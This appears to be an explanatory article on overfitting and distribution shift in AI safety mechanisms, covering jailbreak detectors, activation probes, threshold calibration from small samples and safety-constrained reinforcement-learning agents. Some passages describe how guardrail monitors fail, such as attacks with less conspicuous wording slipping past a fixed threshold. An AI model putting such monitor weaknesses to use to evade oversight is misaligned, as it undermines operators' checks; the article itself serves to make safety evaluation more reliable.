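# Overfitting in AI safety mechanisms tuned to their own metrics

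## What is tuned in a safety mechanism, and what counts as overfitting?

In statistics and machine learning, overfitting means fitting a model so closely to one set of data that its results there overstate how well it will do on new data of the same kind. People usually use the term for predictive models, such as image classifiers, but it applies equally to safety mechanisms in AI systems, because developers also adjust these, often many times, until they do well on some evaluation. If the evaluation result is too favourable, an operator may deploy the mechanism believing it safer than it is.

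Most of the evidence concerns two kinds of mechanism, detectors and safety-constrained agents. A detector scores each input and flags it if the score is high enough. Detectors are at the core of many guardrails, which inspect an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal state and block or flag what they classify as harmful. A safety-constrained agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward (reinforcement learning), subject to a limit on its average amount of unsafe behaviour.

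### What developers adjust in a detector

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if its score is above a threshold. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so the detector misses less harm but produces more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but it doesn't determine how a detector will behave at the threshold an operator chooses.

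The usual way to fix one starts from a false-alarm limit, the highest false-positive rate the operator will accept. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set this out formally for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. Write s(x; R) for the score of prompt x, C for a calibration set of harmless prompts and α for the false-alarm limit. The threshold is then

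$$\tau = Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\{s(x;R) : x \in C\}\right),$$

where Q is the quantile of the calibration scores that leaves a share α of them above it. With a limit of 5% and 200 calibration prompts, one of the settings they used, about ten of the prompts score above the threshold. The false-positive rate that the same threshold then produces on other harmless prompts is the realized false-positive rate, and nothing in the formula forces it to equal α.

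The R in the formula stands for reference data, which some detectors need to score prompts. MTK, for example, compares each new prompt with 1,600 stored examples, half harmless and half harmful. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only the stored examples and kept the test prompts fixed, MTK's recall on one family of attacks, with Mistral as the monitored model, ranged from 0 to 100%. They add that the variation between redraws is not consistently larger than the uncertainty from sampling the test prompts, so the choice of reference data can matter a great deal but is not always the main source of variation.

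Google DeepMind researchers made more of these choices in their work on misuse detection. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms for harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They also trained each probe from 100 random seeds, which set its starting weights, and kept the seed with the lowest error on a validation set. They compared architectures (the calculations that turn activations into a score), ran an automated search for new ones, and varied the training data.

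The effects of these choices varied widely. Picking the best seed instead of the median one reduced the weighted test error by 0.008 on average, but by only 0.003 in the median case. Replacing a simple linear probe with the best architecture reduced the error from 0.064 to 0.025. Training data could matter even more for particular inputs. One type of probe missed 88% of attacks in very long prompts when trained only on short ones, and 1.3% when trained on long ones as well.

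The choice of seed can still be harmful when the average gain from seeds is small. MTK's public release specifies one seed for each of four monitored models, and Tehabsim and colleagues ran 50 seeds for comparison. The released seed ranked first by mean AUROC for three of the models and second for the fourth. They draw no conclusion about how the released seeds were chosen, and mean AUROC varied relatively little between seeds. Still, readers who see only the released configuration see a result from the top of the range.

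### What developers adjust in an agent

An agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In the standard formulation, a constrained Markov decision process, each step yields a reward and sometimes a cost, which stands for unsafe behaviour such as entering a hazard. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a cost limit d:

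$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use a cost limit of 25 for simulated robots whose episodes last at most 1,000 steps, and they point out that the limit applies only to the average. A policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10, well within the limit, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit.

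Many algorithms enforce the limit through a multiplier that sets the penalty for each unit of cost and grows while the average cost is too high. Tetteh and Fleming's controller instead uses a fixed multiplier for each task, roughly 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation and 20 to 30 for locomotion, because rewards differ so much in scale. Developers can also train against a stricter internal limit than the one they report against. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) tunes the limit itself, comparing values of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, and finds both the lowest average cost and the highest average reward at 0.01. One reason developers try several limits is that the strictest may not produce the lowest cost.

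Here too, developers choose the architecture, random seed and training environment. Some also add a shield, which filters the agent's actions at run time and has its own thresholds. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) describes a shield for an agent that recommends insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. The shield penalises actions that would take predicted blood glucose below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit to leave room for prediction error.

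### The tuning gap and the shift gap

Developers fit a detector's weights to training data and pick its threshold on a calibration set, which researchers often call a "validation set", particularly when they also use it to choose among seeds and architectures. They measure the finished mechanism on test data, and deployment data are the inputs it receives in use. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends leaving the test set unused until the end of the analysis, because the lowest test error among several models underestimates the chosen model's error on new data, sometimes substantially. For agents, simulated environments take the place of datasets.

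Suppose a developer reports an error rate from the data used for tuning, and the mechanism later shows a higher error rate in use. Now put a third quantity between the two: the error on fresh data, drawn in the same way as the tuning data, that played no part in any choice. Then

$$\text{deployed} - \text{reported} = \underbrace{(\text{fresh} - \text{reported})}_{\text{tuning gap}} + \underbrace{(\text{deployed} - \text{fresh})}_{\text{shift gap}}.$$

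The tuning gap is overfitting in the strict sense. The shift gap is the further loss from distribution shift, which occurs when the data met in use differ in kind from the data used for tuning. This split follows *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which divides the accuracy that image classifiers lost on a new test set into an adaptivity gap, a distribution gap and a term for sampling error. The extra term arises because the new accuracy was measured on a finite sample. With 10,000 images, it is about one percentage point either way.

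The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any mechanism. Either gap can be negative, for instance when real traffic is easier than the tuning data. If the developer reports the error on a test set that had no influence on the tuning, the tuning gap is zero on average, and any drop in performance during use comes from shift and chance.

Measuring the gaps separately requires data that many studies lack. Kramár and colleagues deliberately drew their validation and test prompts from different distributions to avoid optimising the threshold on the test distribution. For ordinary traffic, one set contained non-coding prompts and the other contained coding prompts. This probably makes the test figure a better guide to real use, but any rise in error from validation to test then combines both gaps.

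### A worked example

In this example, a detector's scores for harmless inputs follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful inputs follow N(3,1). The operator accepts 5% false alarms, which sets the threshold at 1.645, because 5% of harmless inputs score above that. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that score above the threshold, which is Φ(1.355), or 91%, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The AUROC is Φ(3/√2), or 0.983. The table shows what happens when the inputs change but the threshold doesn't.

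| Inputs | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tuned: harmless mean 0, harmful mean 3 | 5.0% | 91% | 0.983 |
| Harmless mean rises to 0.5 | 12.6% | 91% | 0.961 |
| Harmful mean falls to 2 | 5.0% | 64% | 0.921 |
| Both means rise by 0.5 | 12.6% | 97% | 0.983 |

A new group of users who write differently could be enough to raise the harmless scores by half a standard deviation. The mechanism would then flag 126,000 of every million harmless prompts, instead of the 50,000 the operator had planned for. If attackers find less conspicuous wording and the harmful mean falls to 2, the share of attacks that get through rises from 9% to 36%. AUROC barely reflects the increase in false alarms. It falls from 0.983 to 0.961 when only the harmless scores rise, and does not change when all scores rise by the same amount.

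The threshold of 1.645 was correct for the original distribution, so the tuning gap in all of these cases is zero and the whole loss is shift gap. A tuning gap appears once the developer has to estimate the threshold from a sample. Suppose the 95th percentile of the calibration scores happens to be 1.5, which would not be unusual with 200 prompts. The developer reports a false-positive rate of 5%, because 5% of the calibration set scores above 1.5. But 6.7% of fresh harmless inputs of the same kind score above 1.5, as do 15.9% of harmless inputs whose mean score is 0.5. The deployed rate is then 10.9 points higher than the reported rate, with 1.7 points from the tuning gap and 9.2 from the shift gap.

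### Why a drop in use does not by itself show overfitting

An operator who sees 5% in the documentation and 15.9% in the logs cannot tell from those two numbers how much of the gap comes from tuning. People have mistakenly blamed tuning for such gaps before, and the mistake is easier to make when the developer is known to have tried many configurations.

Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost ten years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Slightly harder new images explain the drop better than the conventional view that a decade of adjustment had fitted the models to the old test images. Distinguishing the two explanations required a long series of models. If later models owed their scores to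 tuning on the old test set, they should have lost the most accuracy on the new one, but they tended to lose less than earlier models, and the ranking hardly changed.

Fomin (2026) found a similar result for guardrails in *When Benchmarks Lie*, training probes on a pool of 18 datasets to separate malicious from harmless prompts. In cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the pool for testing, one probe reached an AUROC of 0.996. It reached 0.997 on held-out test prompts from the same sources, but 0.912 on datasets absent from training. By the identity, there is no visible tuning gap and the shift gap is about 0.085, which testing on more prompts from the same sources would not have revealed. The comparison is a little rough, since only six of the datasets supplied held-out test prompts.

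Some researchers would reasonably call this overfitting too, because whether a loss comes from tuning or from shift depends on what counts as data "of the same kind". The probe generalises almost perfectly to new prompts from these particular datasets. But if the population is all the sources from which prompts might come, the probe was trained on a sample of fewer than twenty and has been fitted to their peculiarities. The ambiguity is sharper for agents. Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on a single simulated patient and tested it on others, which can be described as distribution shift or as overfitting to a sample of one. The strict sense of overfitting settles this by convention, treating data as the same kind when they come from the same source by the same procedure as the tuning data. This convention is useful because it separates losses that more data from the same source would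 fix from losses that require new sources or new patients.

### Selection noise, changed data and metric mismatch

Selection noise causes the tuning gap. Measured error depends partly on luck, so a developer who picks the configuration with the lowest measured error tends to pick a lucky one, whether or not it is really better. If 100 seeds all truly miss 10% of attacks and each is measured on its own 500 attack prompts, the measured miss rates will have a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, and the lowest will typically be about 7%. The effect is smaller when the seeds share prompts, because part of the luck is then common to all of them. The shift gap comes from changed data, so it would exist even if the developer had tried only one configuration.

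The identity doesn't cover metric mismatch, because it compares a measure with itself on different data. If developers tune and report an agent's mean cost but the operator cares about its worst episodes, both gaps can be zero and the agent can still be unsafe. On one simulated navigation task, Tetteh and Fleming found that policies from CPO, a standard algorithm, had a mean cost of 19, within the limit of 25, but averaged 139 in the worst tenth of their episodes.

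Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure weakens once people optimise it. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry from an open-science group, credits the best-known wording to Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law covers both selection noise and metric mismatch. Developers need to know which of the two they face, because a larger calibration set reduces selection noise but does not fix a badly chosen metric.

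## How wrong can a threshold be when it is chosen from a small sample?

The necessary size of a calibration set depends on how the developer uses it. Some developers set the threshold from harmless examples alone, to meet a false-alarm limit. Others try many thresholds on a mix of harmless and harmful examples and keep the one with the best measured result. A small sample makes either threshold imprecise, and searching for the best result also inflates the reported accuracy, sometimes by several points. These errors occur even when new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set, so they all count as tuning gap.

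### Setting a false-alarm limit from harmless examples

With the earlier 5% limit and 200 harmless prompts, the natural threshold is the eleventh-largest score, which leaves ten prompts above it. The theory of ranked samples (order statistics) gives the exact distribution of the true false-positive rate, the share of all harmless prompts that score above that threshold.

For each calibration prompt, let u be the share of all harmless inputs that would score higher. A randomly drawn prompt is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so u is uniform between 0 and 1, as long as ties are negligible. The largest calibration score has the smallest u, the second-largest score has the second-smallest u, and so on. If the developer puts the threshold at the k-th largest of n scores, the true false-positive rate is therefore the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. For that number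 to equal p, k − 1 of the others must lie below p and n − k above it, so its density is proportional to p^(k−1)(1−p)^(n−k). This is a beta distribution:

$$\text{true rate} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\, n+1-k), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{k}{n+1}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{k(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}.$$

With n = 200 and k = 11, the true rate has a mean of 5.5% and a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. It lies between about 3% and 8% in 90% of calibration sets and exceeds the 5% limit in 58% of them. In the earlier worked example, the reported rate was 5% and the true rate was 6.7%. A true rate at least that high would occur in about one in five calibration sets.

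The formula depends only on n and k, not on the detector's quality or the shape of its score distribution, so for the same n and k, the false-positive rates of a simple probe and a large classifier are equally uncertain.

The developer can easily remove the half-point excess in the mean by using the tenth-largest score instead, which lowers the mean to 4.98%. But the true rate still exceeds 5% in 45% of calibration sets. An operator usually has only one calibration set, so a rule that is right on average over many sets gives them limited assurance about their own threshold.

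Stricter limits increase the relative error. For a 1% limit and the same 200 prompts, the threshold is the third-largest score. The true rate then has a mean of 1.5% and a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and about one time in four it is more than double the limit. When the threshold is the kth-largest score, the standard deviation is roughly 1/√k of the mean. The precision therefore depends on how many prompts score near or above the threshold, and a calibration set that seems large may contain only two or three of them.

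### How many harmless examples a limit needs

A developer who wants to be 95% sure of staying within the limit has to pick a higher threshold. The highest one that the sample itself can supply is its largest score. The true rate at that score exceeds the limit α only if none of the n examples comes from the top-scoring share α of harmless inputs, which happens with probability (1 − α)^n. If δ is the chance of failure the developer will accept, then

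$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For δ = 5%, the minimum number of harmless examples is roughly three divided by the limit: 59 for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With fewer examples, even a threshold set at the highest score in the sample does not provide the guarantee.

If the calibration set is exactly the minimum size, the threshold has to be the largest score in the set. With 59 examples, the true false-positive rate then averages 1.7%, a third of what the operator was willing to accept. In the worked example, recall would typically fall from 91% to about 77%, purely because the calibration set is small. The threshold also depends on a single prompt, so if someone mislabels one obvious attack as harmless, the threshold jumps to that attack's score.

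### The Neyman-Pearson procedure

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, built a general method on this reasoning. Neyman-Pearson classification takes its name from the theory of hypothesis testing. It looks for the classifier that makes the fewest errors of one kind while keeping errors of the other kind under a fixed limit. Their procedure works with any classifier that produces a score. For a detector with a false-alarm limit, it runs as follows:

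1. Split the harmless examples at random into two halves.
2. Train the detector on one half together with all the harmful examples.
3. Score the n harmless examples in the other half and rank them.
4. For each rank, calculate the chance that a threshold there would break the limit.
5. Use the lowest threshold for which that chance is at most δ.

For the k-th largest score, the chance in step 4 is the probability that at most k − 1 of the n examples come from the top-scoring share α of harmless inputs:

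$$v_k = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j}\, \alpha^{j} (1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

With 200 examples in the second half and both α and δ at 5%, the chance is 6.2% for the sixth-largest score and 2.6% for the fifth-largest. The procedure therefore picks the fifth-largest, and four of the 200 examples, or 2%, score above it. If many inputs share the same score, as they would with a guardrail that rates prompts from 1 to 10, the formula gives an upper bound on the chance, so the guarantee still holds.

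The table compares this threshold with the plain rule, which lets 5% of the calibration scores, rounded down to a whole number, lie above the threshold. The recall figures are for the worked example, where a perfectly placed threshold would give 91%.

| Harmless examples used for the threshold | Standard deviation of the true rate under the plain rule | Examples above the Neyman-Pearson threshold | Typical recall with the Neyman-Pearson threshold |
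|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2.8 points | 0 | 77% |
| 200 | 1.6 points | 4 (2.0%) | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 38 (3.8%) | 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | about 460 (4.6%) | 91% |

The recall lost to the guarantee falls quickly with more data. At 1,000 examples, the loss is about two points, which many operators would probably accept.

Tong and colleagues tested the plain rule on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations each, with scores drawn from two overlapping normal distributions. Only about half of the resulting thresholds kept the true rate under 5%. Five-fold cross-validation did no better, because this simulation had nothing to train, and averaging the rates from five equal parts of the data gives the same rate as the whole sample. The procedure Tong and colleagues proposed kept the true rate within the limit in at least 95% of the datasets.

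A follow-up, *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), restates the procedure and says it needs a minimum sample size because no lower score can give the guarantee if the largest one can't. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, apply the procedure to data arranged in multi-dimensional arrays, with defaults of 10% for both the limit and the chance of breaking it. Those looser settings need only 22 examples.

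The guarantee covers the false-positive rate but not recall. It also requires the examples to be independent draws from one population, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation. Guardrail calibration sets can easily break this condition, because prompts from one conversation or generated from one template resemble each other. A set of 200 such prompts may provide only as much information as a far smaller set of independent ones. The guarantee also does not extend to a different kind of traffic, which requires other methods.

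### Choosing the cutoff with the best measured score

Many developers choose the threshold that best balances missed harm against false alarms on their data, rather than starting from a false-alarm limit. Kramár and colleagues did this when they minimised a weighted error for their probes. The most careful evidence on this practice comes from medicine, where researchers have long tuned diagnostic test cutoffs in the same way.

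Their usual criterion is the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Sensitivity is the medical term for recall, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears, so the index equals recall minus the false-positive rate. It is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. Ghosal (2025), in *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation*, describes three alternatives, such as maximising the product of sensitivity and specificity, and notes that different criteria can lead to different cutoffs. A developer who tries several criteria is therefore tuning the criterion as well as the threshold.

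Two papers found that choosing a cutoff from the data exaggerates a test's accuracy, especially in small samples: Ewald's *Post hoc choice of cut points introduced bias to diagnostic research* (2006) and *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (2008), by Leeflang, Moons and colleagues. Most of the early studies used made-up score distributions, so they didn't show how large the bias would be with real patients.

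Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured how wrong a cutoff chosen from a small sample can be for the PHQ-9, a widely used questionnaire. They pooled 100 earlier studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 (about 10%) had major depression. They treated this pool as the entire population, so they knew its best cutoff, which was a score of 8 or higher, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples from the pool at each of four sizes. In each sample, they picked the cutoff with the highest Youden index and recorded the accuracy that a researcher with only that sample would have reported.

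With 100 participants, the chosen cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of the samples produced the correct one. With 1,000 participants, the range narrowed to 5 to 11. Only 33% of these samples produced the correct cutoff, although 79% came within one point of it. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between the reported accuracy and the population's accuracy at a cutoff of 8. The number of cases is calculated as 10% of each sample.

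| Participants per sample | Expected cases | Sensitivity, chosen cutoff | Specificity, chosen cutoff | Sensitivity, cutoff fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| 200 | 20 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 500 | 51 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | 102 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The last column shows the control, in which Levis and colleagues fixed the cutoff at 8 in advance. The bias almost disappeared at every sample size. Small samples still gave scattered results, but they were right on average. Every sample came from the same pool, so a change of data cannot explain the overstatement. It must come from using the same people to choose the cutoff and to measure its accuracy.

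These figures probably understate the tuning gap, because they compare the reported accuracy with that of the best cutoff, which most samples did not pick. In samples of 100, the two errors together overstate the Youden index by 7.0 points. The cutoff a sample picked can't have a higher true index than the best one, so its reported index was too high by at least 7.0 points on average. In samples of 1,000, the same sum gives at least 1.2 points.

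The average errors in specificity were small, but the errors in individual samples could be large. When the chosen cutoff was 5 or lower, the sample's specificity was 16 to 17 points below the population's figure, and when it was 11 or higher, 9 to 11 points above. Sensitivity was too high at the low cutoffs and too low at the high ones. Even samples in which the correct cutoff was chosen overstated sensitivity on average, because a cutoff is more likely to be chosen in samples where it performs well by chance.

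*Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools* (2021), an earlier study with the same design, reports similar figures for another questionnaire, the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale. Sensitivity was overstated by 6.5 percentage points in samples of 100 and 1.4 points in samples of 1,000. The best cutoff was easier to find than in the later study, and 71% of the samples of 1,000 produced it.

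The bias isn't inevitable. *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12* compared two mental-health scales, choosing cutoffs on three-quarters of the data and checking them on the rest. On the rest, sensitivity and specificity were as likely to rise as to fall. For the shorter scale, the best cutoffs on three-quarters of the data were the same as on all of it. This fits the resampling studies, since the bias should vanish once a sample is large enough to determine the best cutoff.

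Most published studies are smaller. The 100 studies in the PHQ-9 pool had a median of 194 participants and 28 cases, and their best cutoffs ranged from 3 to 18. Levis and colleagues point out that researchers often attribute such differences to the kind of people in each study and recommend a separate cutoff for each group, although the best cutoff varies just as widely between samples from a single population. Guardrail developers could make the same mistake. If the best threshold on 100 medical prompts differs from the best threshold on 100 legal ones, that alone is weak evidence that the two fields need different thresholds.

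The practice continues even though the problem is known. Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn’t fit all*, calls it "threshold overfitting" and argues that diagnostic studies seldom acknowledge it. He finds that reviewers often rate such studies as having a low risk of bias because they see that a threshold was used and assume the researchers fixed it beforehand. The paper is a narrative review, so it is better evidence that this happens often than of exactly how often.

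### Why the rarer class suffers most

In a sample of 100 people, ten of whom have depression, each case accounts for ten points of sensitivity, while each person without depression accounts for about one point of specificity. Lowering the cutoff just enough to catch one more case therefore adds ten points to the measured index, while the extra false alarms subtract perhaps two or three. Choosing the cutoff with the highest index will favor cutoffs that produce these jumps, even though the jumps mostly reflect which ten patients happened to be in the sample. At a fixed cutoff of 8, chance alone gives measured sensitivity a standard deviation of 13 points in such a sample, compared with 4 points for specificity.

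Levis and colleagues also note that people without depression mostly have low scores, with a median of 3, while the scores of people with depression spread widely around 13. Moving the cutoff through the middle of the range therefore changes sensitivity a good deal and specificity less, so there is more to gain by fitting the cutoff to the people with depression.

For guardrails, the rare class is usually harmful prompts, particularly for a new type of attack. Harmless prompts are easy to collect in bulk, but they don't make up for the shortage. A developer who tunes a threshold on 10,000 harmless prompts and only ten attacks will probably report a recall that is too high. The size of the bias in the PHQ-9 study doesn't carry over directly to guardrails. If a detector separates the two classes much better than a depression questionnaire does, its recall is already close to 100% and can't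 be overstated by much. The bias is likely to be larger for difficult attacks that a detector catches only some of the time, which are also the ones an operator most needs to know about.

A developer with few attacks can avoid the bias by setting the threshold from harmless prompts alone and using the attacks only to measure recall. If the attacks were also not used to train the detector, the measured recall is right on average, however few attacks there are. It is still imprecise, with a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points for 20 attacks and a true recall of 90%. Avoiding the bias is a good reason to set the threshold by a false-alarm limit rather than by searching for the best index when harmful examples are scarce.

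Some operators care more about missed harm than about false alarms and would rather limit misses. The Neyman-Pearson procedure allows this if the harmful and harmless examples swap roles, but the minimum sample size then applies to the harmful ones. Tong and colleagues had too few such examples when they applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings. Only 60 of their 6,365 observations preceded a killing, and half of those 60 are not enough to guarantee a miss rate under 5% with 95% confidence. Based on their best classifier's results, they suggest that a 20% limit on missed killings, with 90% confidence, might be reasonable if users can accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

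To show with 95% confidence that a guardrail misses no more than 5% of a type of attack, a developer needs at least 59 independent examples that had no influence on the threshold, and the guardrail has to catch every one. If it catches 20 out of 20, the developer can report a measured recall of 100%, but can claim with 95% confidence only that the true recall is above 86%.

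## Does repeated use of a benchmark inflate safety scores?

Developers often test many variants of a safety mechanism on the same benchmark. The best score tends to overstate how well its variant performs, because chance partly determines which variant scores highest. In theory the overstatement can be large, but it was small in the best-studied cases, which come from image recognition and machine-learning competitions. The evidence for safety benchmarks is weaker, mostly because the new prompts researchers used to check old scores were also harder than the old ones.

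### Picking the best of many variants

Suppose a developer tests N variants on n items each, and all of them have the same true accuracy p. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of s = √(p(1−p)/n), and for n in the hundreds its error is close to normal. Write Xᵢ for the error of variant i. For any positive number t,

$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i X_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t \max_i X_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,tX_i}\big] \;=\; N e^{\,t^2 s^2/2}.$$

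The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of N positive numbers is never more than their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t bounds the expected maximum by ln N/t + ts²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/s, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i X_i] \le s\sqrt{2 \ln N}.$$

In the earlier example of 100 seeds, with a true accuracy of 90% and 500 items each, s is 1.34 percentage points and the bound is 4.1 points. The bound is slightly loose, because the expected maximum of 100 independent normal errors is 2.51 standard errors, or about 3.4 points. The table extends the example to other numbers of variants and items.

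| Independent variants tested | Expected excess, 500 items | Expected excess, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 3.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 10,000 | 5.2 points | 1.2 points |

The number of items affects the excess much more than the number of variants does. Increasing the variants from 100 to 10,000 adds less than two points to the excess, while increasing the items from 500 to 10,000 removes more than three-quarters of it. On a benchmark with 100 harmful prompts, the best score among ten independent variants would overstate a true recall of 90% by 4.6 points.

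The bound also holds when the variants differ in quality, as long as s is the largest of their standard errors, because the winner's error can't exceed the largest error in the group. If one variant is clearly better than the rest, it wins regardless of its error, and the excess is close to zero. The excess is also smaller when the variants make similar mistakes. If the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1−ρ).

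### When each variant depends on earlier scores

So far we have assumed that the developer chooses variants without looking at the benchmark. In practice, people use the scores to decide what to try next. Each score then reveals a little about the benchmark's answers, and this information can accumulate. Statisticians call the study of this problem adaptive data analysis.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much repeated submissions can inflate a score on a competition leaderboard. A contestant submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each item. On average, the kept lists match the right answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. On a test of 500 items, the vote scores about 60% with 100 random lists and about 79% with 1,000. On new items, it would be right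 about half the time. Submitting the best single list instead would score about 56% on the original test with 100 lists and 57% with 1,000.

In general, this strategy inflates the score by order √(k/n), whereas choosing from a list fixed in advance inflates it by order √(log k/n). In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) note that the strategy resembles the common practice of combining selected models into an ensemble. No serious guardrail developer submits random answers, but one who combines the detectors that did best on a benchmark, and then reports the combination's score on that benchmark, is doing something similar.

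Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, restricts what the contestant learns. For each submission, the leaderboard does the following:

1. It measures the submission's error on the hidden test items.
2. If the error beats the contestant's previous best by more than a set margin, it releases the new error, rounded.
3. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

A submission that narrowly misses the margin therefore gets the same feedback as one that fails completely. Because errors lie between 0 and 1, a margin of one percentage point allows only about 100 improvements, however many submissions there are. With a suitable margin, k submissions and n test examples, the error in the reported best score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the contestant uses. No method can guarantee better than order √(log k/n), so the Ladder's guarantee is fairly close to the best possible.

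Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that needs no preset margin. It requires a new submission to beat the previous best by at least one standard error of the difference between them. They simulated the random-list strategy with 4,000 items on the leaderboard and 8,000 held back. An ordinary leaderboard gave a strongly biased score, while the Ladder's bias was small. When they reran 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the rerun is evidence that the Ladder does no harm but doesn't show that it reduces overfitting.

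Dwork and colleagues proposed a different protection, the reusable holdout, which adds random noise to the answers. The noise makes each answer less exact, but it hides the small differences that the majority-vote strategy relies on. According to Mania and colleagues, the reusable holdout supports quadratically more questions than a plain test set in the worst case. If a plain test set could safely be used for 100 questions, a noisy one of the same size could be used for roughly 10,000. A guardrail developer could use either method internally by having a separate team hold the test prompts and return only the filtered or noisy scores.

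### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

The researchers who reused ImageNet and CIFAR-10 had no such protection, yet later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones on the new test sets that Recht and colleagues built. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. Growing overfitting would have made these gains smaller than one point. The new ImageNet images came from the same photo site and a similar period as the originals, and paid workers did nearly the same task of picking out images that matched a label.

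The same team also showed that a test set's difficulty can easily change by accident. They built three correctly labelled test sets from one pool of candidate images. The sets differed in how often workers had picked the images.

| Average share of workers who picked the image | Change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

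A researcher who had built only the first set could have concluded that models were badly overfitted, while one who had built only the third would have found no problem. The first set produced the largest drop even though it most closely matched the original images, which workers had picked 71% of the time. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the slopes would not show whether tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount. Checking for that would require a random part of the original data that nobody had used.

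Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, usually splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. Both parts then contain the same kind of data, so a difference between the scores must come from tuning or chance. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

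Of these competitions, 34 used accuracy as the score. The average difference between public and private accuracy was mostly within two points either way, with no tendency for the public score to be higher. The five competitions with larger differences all had obvious defects, such as a non-random split or a test set of about 100 items. In the four largest competitions, the gap among the top tenth of submissions was at most about one point. One of these four received 24,263 submissions on only 3,171 public items. For that many independent submissions with a true accuracy of 90%, the bound allows an excess of 2.4 points, but the top submissions did slightly better on the private items.

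Roelofs and colleagues found some overfitting. Large gaps were more common than chance alone would explain, especially among the top submissions, but the effects were small. They suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. The safety test sets discussed below are all much smaller.

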